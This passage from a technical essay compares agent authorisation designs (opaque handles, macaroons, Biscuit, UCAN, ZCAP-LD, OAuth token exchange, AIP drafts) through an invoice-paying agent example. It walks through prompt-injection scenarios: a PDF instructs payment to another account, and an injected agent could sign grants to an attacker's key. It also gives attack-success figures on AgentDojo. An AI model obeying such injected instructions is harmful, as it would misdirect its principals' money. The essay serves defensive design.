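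For an agent that reads strangers' documents, this seems a good trade-off if each agent has one job and a small store. Replacing the table with references that the model holds would bring back the risk of leaking them and add little protection against a model that chooses badly.

### Would opaque handles help?

The harness could also show the model a handle, a short label that means nothing outside the harness, and keep the real resource and its permission in the table. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, use handles for data. When their agent reads an invoice, this happens:

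1. A trusted gateway stores the invoice and gives the model a handle, written INV_42 for readability, with a short summary. The gateway replaces details such as account numbers and email addresses with tokens.
2. The model proposes sending INV_42 to an approver.
3. The gateway adds the caller and session and writes out the complete request in a fixed form. A policy engine approves exactly that request.
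4. An executor, the only component that can send email, checks that the request still matches the approval and that nobody has used the approval before. Only then does it replace the handle with the invoice and send it.

If anyone changes the recipient after step 3, the approval no longer matches. AgentCap's tokens don't have this property.

Ma and Schmid tested the handles and the executor's check separately on 24 attacked workflows. Secrets leaked between agents in five workflows without handles and in none with them, even when the executor's check was off. Handles don't prevent unauthorised actions, so the executor has to do that. In another test, it refused all 25 forged or altered requests and accepted four legitimate ones. These samples are small, but the design also implies that the executor's check can't prevent every leak, since a secret can leak before any agent proposes an action.

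On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, SecureClaw reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 31.48% to 0.64% (4 of 629). The share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 70.1% to 60.8%. In three of the four remaining successful attacks, the policy allowed the type of action but didn't tie it closely enough to the right recipient.

A handle for paying Birch Paper would have a similar limit. The model couldn't use an account number from a PDF, because the `pay` tool would accept only handles that the harness had issued. Niyikiza calls this selection without construction. It removes the problem of interpreting strings, but the model could still select the wrong handle, as it could with 400 payers.

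Rice pointed out in Karp's thread that systems usually hide unreadable labels behind an interface that people can understand, and doubted that this works when the user is an AI. The model can't choose between PAYER_17 and PAYER_18 without a description of each, so the description serves as a name, which an attacker can imitate. The company therefore has to write the descriptions itself, from its own register.

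Another option is to let a program hold the references. Cloudflare offers sandboxes for model-written code, and the developer chooses which bindings (connections to resources) the code receives and whether it can reach the network. TACIT goes further by type-checking the program before it runs. In both cases the model supplies only text, and the program that uses the references can't be persuaded to depart from its code. The text may still be wrong, so the choice of references matters as much as before.

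Handles help most when there are few of them. If the agent's table contains only one payer for one bill, an attacker has almost nothing to choose from.

### One payment call

A bill for 3,100 euros arrives from Birch Paper for order 119. Before the model reads it, ordinary code finds the order in the purchasing system and confirms that the warehouse has received the goods. The harness then adds one entry to this instance's table, which permits a single payment of 3,100 euros to Birch Paper's registered account for order 119, until 18:00. The model sees the handle P1 with the description "Birch Paper, order 119". The `pay` tool accepts only a handle.

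The PDF contains an injected instruction to pay a different account. `pay` has no argument for an account number, so the model tries P9, a handle mentioned in the PDF. This instance has no entry for P9, so the harness refuses the call. The model then calls `pay` with P1, and the harness uses up that entry and sends the order to the bank. When the model mistakenly calls `pay` again, the harness refuses that call too.

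A forged bill for order 119 could have triggered the same payment, but the money would have gone to Birch Paper, once, for goods that had arrived.

The bank receives a payment order from a recognised instance of the invoice agent. It can't see the company's table, so it has to take the company's word that an entry there allowed the payment.

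## Signed delegation, and the choice between identity and possession

The company could attach a signed grant to each request, so that the bank can check for itself what the company allowed. The grant has to work outside the company's systems, and the invoice agent should be able to pass part of it to a sub-agent that the bank has never dealt with. Several token formats make this possible, but designers of agent security disagree about whether the bank should look at who is asking or at what permission the requester can present.

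### Macaroons and their caveats

Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons, a kind of permission token, in 2014. Macaroons rely on a keyed hash, written HMAC(key, message), which nobody can compute without the key. Suppose the bank has a secret K and issues a macaroon for the company's account, which has the label id:

t₀ = HMAC(K, id)

The company receives id and t₀. It can then add conditions, called caveats, without contacting the bank. Each caveat uses the previous result as its key:

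t₁ = HMAC(t₀, "action = read")

t₂ = HMAC(t₁, "time < 14:10")

The company passes on id, both caveats and t₂, but keeps t₀ and t₁. The agent that receives them can add another caveat by computing t₃ from t₂. It can't remove the time limit, because that would require t₁, which it can't compute from t₂. When a request arrives, the bank recomputes the whole chain from K, compares the last value with the one it received, and checks that the request satisfies each caveat.

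A caveat can also depend on another service. The company might require confirmation from its approval service, and the agent would have to collect a second macaroon from that service and present both.

*AIP* objects that every service able to check a macaroon can also forge one, because both require K. This matters little while the bank issues the macaroon and is the only one to check it. It matters more if several services accept the same macaroon, or if the bank and the company dispute a payment, because the bank could have made the macaroon itself. Macaroons are also bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. In NostrAgent, Larsen and Moghaddam tie a macaroon to one agent by putting the agent's public key in the macaroon's identifier.

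### Biscuit, UCAN and ZCAP-LD

Signatures remove the need for a shared secret. A Biscuit token is a series of signed blocks, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check it. Each block can contain conditions in Datalog, a small logic language. These two have the same effect as the caveats above:

```
check if operation("read");
check if time($t), $t <= 2026-12-05T14:10:00Z;
```

Every check in every block must succeed, so a holder who adds a block can only narrow what the token permits. An ordinary Biscuit includes the private key for signing the next block, which makes it a bearer token as well.

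UCAN (User Controlled Authorization Networks) and ZCAP-LD (Authorization Capabilities for Linked Data) use a separate signed grant for each step of a delegation, and each grant names its receiver by a DID. *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a working-group draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), compares the two in detail. A UCAN grant has one command and a policy on its arguments. Commands form a hierarchy, so a grant for /crud covers /crud/read but not /stack/pop. A ZCAP-LD grant, or zCap, has a web address and a list of allowed actions. A holder can narrow it by removing actions, bringing the expiry forward or lengthening the address so that it covers less.

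Spending limits are a weak point. ZCAP-LD reserves a place for extra conditions, but existing deployments leave it empty. UCAN defines how to write a policy but provides no shared terms for one. With either, the bank would have to publish its own term for "at most 5,000 euros". KYA-OS, a version of ZCAP-LD that puts each grant inside a verifiable credential, does define a maximum amount.

| Format | Who can check it | How a holder narrows it | Who can use a stolen copy |
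|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | Anyone with the issuer's secret | Adds a caveat | Anyone |
| Biscuit | Anyone with the issuer's public key | Adds a block of checks | Anyone, unless a check requires a key |
| UCAN | Anyone who can look up the DIDs | Signs a grant to the next holder | Only someone with the holder's key |
| ZCAP-LD | Anyone who can look up the DIDs | Signs a grant to the next holder | Only someone with the holder's key |

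*AIP* criticises UCAN for relying on DIDs, which it associates with blockchains, and for nesting tokens, which makes them grow quickly with each hop. Neither criticism applies to every deployment. did:key and did:web need no blockchain, and Zagidulin and Caballero describe current UCAN grants as linked by hash.

### One chain, checked by the bank

Birch Paper writes that it never received 4,200 euros for order 118. The invoice agent starts a sub-agent to search the company's bank transactions, and at 14:02 the sub-agent sends the bank a request with a chain in the style of ZCAP-LD:

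| Grant | Signer | Holder | Actions | Address at the bank | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | None; the bank's own record | Company | All | /accounts/acme | Never |
| G1 | Company | Invoice agent | read, pay | /accounts/acme/main | 18:00 |
| G2 | Invoice agent | Sub-agent | read | /accounts/acme/main/transactions | 14:10 |

The invoice agent's key for logging in has no authority to pass on permissions, so the company has added a separate delegation key to the agent's DID document. The sub-agent's identifier is a did:key that the harness created a moment earlier. The bank makes seven checks:

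1. Root: Its own records show that the company's DID controls the account.
2. Signatures: The company's delegation key signed G1, and the invoice agent's signed G2.
3. Links: G2 contains G1's identifier as its parent, and its signer is the holder that G1 names.
4. Narrowing: {read} ⊆ {read, pay}, G2's address lies below G1's, and 14:10 is before 18:00.
5. Expiry: Neither grant has expired.
6. Revocation: Neither grant is on the bank's list of cancelled ones.
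7. Request: The sub-agent's key signed this request, its action and address fall within G2, and nobody has sent it before.

If the sub-agent edits G2 to add "pay", check 2 fails. If a misled invoice agent signs a grant that lasts until 20:00, the signature is valid but check 4 fails. If the company cancels G1 at 14:03, the sub-agent's next request fails because check 6 covers every grant in the chain.

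The bank needs to know only the company in advance. It never registered the sub-agent, and the invoice agent created G2 without contacting anyone. The checks don't track total spending, so a limit that several sub-agents share still needs a ledger.

### Bearer tokens and tokens tied to a key

Zagidulin and Caballero consider bearer tokens dangerous at every layer of an agent system, mainly because they end up in logs and in the text that models read. Larsen and Moghaddam describe UCANs as bearer tokens, but this seems to be a mistake, since the holder must sign each use with its own key. As with DPoP, a copied token is useless without the key.

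The protection depends on where the key is kept. KYA-OS lets the agent's process hold its own key by default, while UCAN and ZCAP-LD leave the choice to whoever deploys them. Zagidulin and Caballero recommend keeping the key outside the agent, as InterSAGE does.

Another risk of offline delegation is that an injection could cause the invoice agent to sign a grant to an attacker's key. That chain would pass all seven checks, and no server would have seen it before the attacker used it. The signing service should therefore sign grants only to keys that the company's own harness has created. The formats don't require this.

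Some designers prefer to forbid delegation. Zagidulin and Caballero call this an anti-pattern, because the holder can still share its key or relay requests for someone else, and the log then shows the wrong user. Their objection is strong for an agent with free access to the network, but weaker for one whose harness holds the key and controls every outgoing message, since that agent cannot share the key or relay requests without the harness.

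### OAuth token exchange

OAuth has an extension called token exchange, with which the company's authorisation server creates each new link:

1. The invoice agent sends the server the finance director's token and its own.
2. The server returns a new token. Its subject is the director, and a field called "act" names the invoice agent as the one acting.
3. The sub-agent exchanges that token for another. The "act" field now names the sub-agent, with the invoice agent nested inside.

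The result can show who acts for whom, but not that each permission was narrower than the one before. The standard allows a client to ask for less and a server to grant less, but requires neither. Services are supposed to treat the earlier actors as information only. Zagidulin and Caballero know of no deployment that exposes such a chain. Cancelling one token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens derived from it, and a bank that checks tokens locally will keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires.

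*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South and colleagues, 2025) builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a login standard based on OAuth. One signed token identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do. An auditor can therefore identify the user and the agent, whose identities a shared login would hide. But a holder can't narrow the permissions in this kind of signed token without obtaining or signing another, an objection that *AIP* raises against similar designs.

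AAuth, a draft by the OAuth author Dick Hardt, drops the narrowing rule when one agent calls another, on the grounds that a server that knows the purpose of the whole task can judge each step more flexibly than a subset test. Suppose the invoice agent asks a delivery firm's agent whether the paper has arrived. To answer, that agent has to check a warehouse system that the invoice agent can't read, so a strict subset rule would block a reasonable request. A capability designer would have the delivery agent use its own permission for the warehouse and return only the answer, as Hardy wanted the compiler to do with its statistics file. Both approaches allow the lookup, but AAuth needs a live, trusted server at every hop.

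### Three proposals called AIP

Three separate proposals are called Agent Identity Protocol: the Biscuit-based *AIP*, the draft by Singla (2026), *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, and the system that Cao and Arango Gutierrez (2026) describe in *Agent Identity Protocol*.

| | Singla | Cao and Arango Gutierrez | *AIP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Individual IETF draft | Individual IETF draft, expired in September | Paper with working code |
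| Agent's identifier | did:aip, from a hash of its key | A registry's address and a random number | A domain name or a public key |
| Where the permissions are | In a registry | In a policy file at a proxy | In the token |
| Chain of delegation | Yes | No | Yes |

In Singla's draft, a registry stores a signed list of each agent's permissions. The agent sends a token containing the chain of grants from a person or organisation down to itself, and the service checks it in twelve steps. An agent can't be the root of a chain or appear in it twice, and each agent's permissions must appear in its parent's list, with limits at least as strict as the parent's. Low-risk requests can rely on a revocation list that the registry updates every 15 minutes. Sensitive requests need a live lookup and a DPoP proof.

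Sensitive requests depend heavily on the registry, although Singla describes the protocol as decentralised. For the chain from company to invoice agent to sub-agent, the bank may need six registry lookups to fetch two public keys, two revocation records and two permission lists. If the registry is down, the bank must refuse the request. Sensitive requests also require did:web, so the bank would reject the company's did:webvh identifier, even though did:webvh provides a better history.

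The draft is still changing. Its April version gave agents identifiers of 32 hexadecimal characters, but also required programmers to write out a full SHA-256 hash, which has 64. Two programs could shorten the hash differently and give one agent two identifiers. The April version also stated that the protocol satisfied a NIST authentication level, while Singla's June version leaves any such claim to implementers. The June version expires on 12 December 2026.

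Cao and Arango Gutierrez focus on individual tool calls. The agent signs the tool's name, the time, a unique number and a hash of the arguments. A proxy checks the signature and the policy, then forwards the call, refuses it or holds it for a person to review.

Prakash's Biscuit-based *AIP* puts everything in one token. An authority block sets the limits, each agent that delegates adds a signed block with a stated purpose, and the last agent can add a block recording the result and its cost. Prakash measured 340 to 380 extra bytes per delegation and less than a millisecond to check a chain of five. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. It also rejected all 600 attempted attacks, but these targeted the tokens, so the result doesn't show what happens when a prompt injection misleads an agent that holds a valid token.

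### Does possession remove the registry?

The argument for possession begins with the number of agents. Deville's DIF article *Authorising Autonomous Agents at Scale* estimates that 100 employees using three AI services could start 3,000 agent instances a day. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early DIF draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, argues that nobody can keep access-list entries for agents that appear and vanish so quickly. With signed grants, the bank needs an entry only for the company.

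This is a good argument against registering every instance, but identity systems don't have to do that. In SPIFFE, one rule covers every process that matches it. Possession still requires some lookups. The bank has to find the company's current keys, and Zagidulin and Caballero found that in every system they examined, revocation requires somebody to reach a live record. UCAN doesn't specify how news of a revocation spreads or what happens when part of the network is unreachable.

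### Does identity create confused deputies?

If the bank looks up the invoice agent's permissions, it grants the request regardless of who chose the account number. A signed grant includes the account, which is why Zagidulin and Caballero rate UCAN and ZCAP-LD as resistant to confused deputies by construction. They answer "No" for Cedar, a policy language that decides by identity.

A broad grant weakens this protection. G1 covers the whole main account, so its holder still has to name a transaction separately. Bucci and colleagues suggest that the holder first sign itself a narrower grant for the one resource it means to use. That helps if ordinary code picks the resource, but much less if the model picks it after reading a hostile PDF.

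Identity systems can also name the resource in the token, as AAuth does in three of its four modes. Zagidulin and Caballero accept that an OAuth token for a single service, combined with the request's address, behaves much like a capability. The criticism therefore applies to systems that grant access based on identity alone.

### Who is responsible?

Bucci and colleagues compare an agent's identifier to the serial number of a car. A driver who is hit from behind wants to know who was driving the other car, and its serial number is of little use. Nobody can punish an agent, so responsibility has to fall on whoever gave it the task or supplied it.

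According to Deville, when several agents share one person's login and have no serial numbers, nobody can tell them apart in the records, and cancelling the login stops all of them. A useful audit log and the ability to stop one agent both seem to require identity.

Supporters of possession reply that this describes impersonation. Bucci and colleagues call something delegation only if the owner can cancel it separately and attribute its use to the receiver. In the chain above, G1 and G2 have different holders, each request has a signature from one of them, and the company can cancel either grant. Responsibility then passes from hop to hop. The bank complains to the company, which traces the request to G1, and the invoice agent's records identify the sub-agent, so the bank never needs to know the sub-agent's name.

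The Horton protocol does something similar for object capabilities, which traditionally record nothing about who uses them. Miller, Donnelley and Karp described it in 2007, in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*. Suppose the invoice agent uses a bank object and wants to share it with the sub-agent:

1. The invoice agent's reference goes through a pair of forwarders that attribute each call to the invoice agent.
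2. When the agent passes the reference on, its forwarder asks the bank's side for a new one in the sub-agent's name.
3. The bank's side creates it, records that the invoice agent made the introduction, and seals it so that only the sub-agent can open it.
4. The bank's side attributes later calls through this forwarder to the sub-agent, and can switch it off without affecting the invoice agent.

The programs still pass references as usual, because the forwarders do the extra work. An agent could invent a sub-agent to take the blame, so the bank should hold the introducer responsible until the bank has an independent reason to trust the sub-agent.

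Tracing responsibility hop by hop works less well when one of the hops is an agent. If the invoice agent crashed and kept no record, it can't answer questions about a sub-agent. Bucci and colleagues admit that being unable to punish agents removes nearly all the benefit of tracing responsibility to them. They also think it can be unfair to blame the person who wrote an innocent prompt. The chain can therefore show where authority came from without settling who should pay for the damage.

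### What key binding cannot replace

Deville gives an example that is harder for possession alone. A travel agent books a rental car and later has to cancel it, and nobody could have granted permission to cancel that booking before it existed. Deville proposes that the rental firm return a cancellation permission with the booking, and that only the agent that made the booking be able to use this permission.

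The bank could do the same for a scheduled payment, but it would have to decide what "the agent that made it" means. A permission tied to the running instance's key stops working after the nightly restart, when the new instance has a new key. If the bank ties the permission to the invoice agent's DID instead, the new instance can cancel the payment. A long-lived agent therefore needs a durable identity in this case, even though the permission is a capability.

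Deville also reports Zagidulin's worry that an agent may combine permissions from different sources in a way neither source intended. Knowing that both permissions belong to the same agent makes it possible to have a rule against combining them.

Few people now defend relying on identity alone or possession alone. In the evaluation by Zagidulin and Caballero, UCAN and ZCAP-LD meet all five criteria on the mechanics of delegation, but only partly meet those on accountability and policy. KYA-OS adds a named responsible party and fully meets the accountability criterion, but the bank has to fetch the chain from a registry, and holders can't cancel their own grants. Zagidulin and Caballero recommend combining existing systems, using capabilities to pass on authority and an identity system at the root. Karp, who helped design Horton, contributed to both DIF reports, so their preference for capabilities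 is unsurprising. NIST starts from identity, but its tenets include minimal, temporary access as well as a distinct identity for each agent.

### Authority from an approved decision

He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, give the agent no standing permission at all, whether through its name or through a token. Applied to a payment, their design works like this:

1. The invoice agent proposes to pay Birch Paper 3,100 euros.
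2. Trusted software writes a "justification proof", a structured record of the action, the relevant facts, the policies, the risk and the widest permission that could result.
3. Several evaluators examine the same record, and each approves, rejects or abstains.
4. If enough of them approve, a broker issues a temporary credential, the execution identity, which can't exceed the limit in the record.
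5. The software stores the record, the votes, the credential and the outcome together. It also stores refusals.

He and Yu call the agent's own identity "metadata for the decision, not the source of authority" and describe the execution identity as a capability for one decision. Their design therefore bases authority on possession, with a formal approval step before anyone holds the capability. AgentCap's token for each call is similar but relies on a single policy engine.

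The prototype by He and Yu controls cloud infrastructure and has seven evaluators, including policy checkers, a simulator and a route to a human reviewer. A low-risk change needs three approvals from at least two kinds of evaluator, and a high-risk one needs four from at least three. Different kinds can catch different mistakes, but if they all rely on the same false delivery record, their agreement adds no assurance. He and Yu tested the prototype on 10,000 synthetic requests, and they caution that even a perfect score would show only that the software enforced its own rules.

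### A stolen token

Suppose a thief copies the sub-agent's token from a log at 14:02, and the company notices at 14:05.

If the token is a macaroon or an ordinary Biscuit, the thief can read the company's transactions until 14:05 if the bank can cancel the token, and otherwise until 14:10. The thief can't make payments, because the limits are part of the token. An OAuth bearer token that the bank checks locally would also work until it expires, whatever the company does at 14:05. With G2, or with a sensitive request under Singla's draft, the thief gets nothing without the sub-agent's key.

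He and Yu call an execution identity non-transferable, but their prototype uses temporary credentials from Amazon's cloud, which normally work for anyone who copies them. Credentials for destructive actions last a median of five minutes. A thief could use a copied credential only for the approved action, and would have to get past the broker's final checks.

The loss is much worse if the thief steals the invoice agent's delegation key and G1. The thief can then sign new grants to any number of other keys without contacting a server. Cancelling G1 stops all of these grants at the bank, because they all depend on it. But the invoice agent may hold grants from other firms, and possibly nobody has a complete list of them. Singla's registry can revoke the agent everywhere in one step, but this also stops its legitimate work. Replacing the key in the agent's DID document is more precise, because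 grants that name the DID remain valid.

### A sub-agent that lives ten seconds

The sub-agent needs ten seconds to search the transactions. With a signed chain, the harness generates a key, the signing service signs G2, and the sub-agent can start. When it stops, the harness deletes the key, and nobody has to remove an entry from a list. G2 could expire after one minute instead of eight.

Singla's draft has a category for short-lived agents, but the company must still register each one and state its task, and the registry revokes it afterwards. With live lookups, the bank might make six registry requests for a program that makes only one request. With the 15-minute revocation list, the sub-agent could start and finish 90 times between updates, so only a short expiry, not revocation, can protect anyone from it. Token exchange needs one call to the company's server, which adds little work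 if the server is running. He and Yu's design suits this case badly if the evaluators include a person, who would take longer to answer than the sub-agent takes to finish.

Naming the sub-agent would add little, because it will never make another request and can't be held accountable for this one. The invoice agent will still exist tomorrow, so the company can keep the record of why the agent signed G2 under its durable identity.

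The sub-agent finds the payment of 4,200 euros to Birch Paper and stops. The bank's log now contains the sub-agent's public key and the delegation chain. An auditor who asks about the request in March can follow G2 to the invoice agent and G1 to the company. The company's own log has to supply the rest, including the letter from Birch Paper that started the search.
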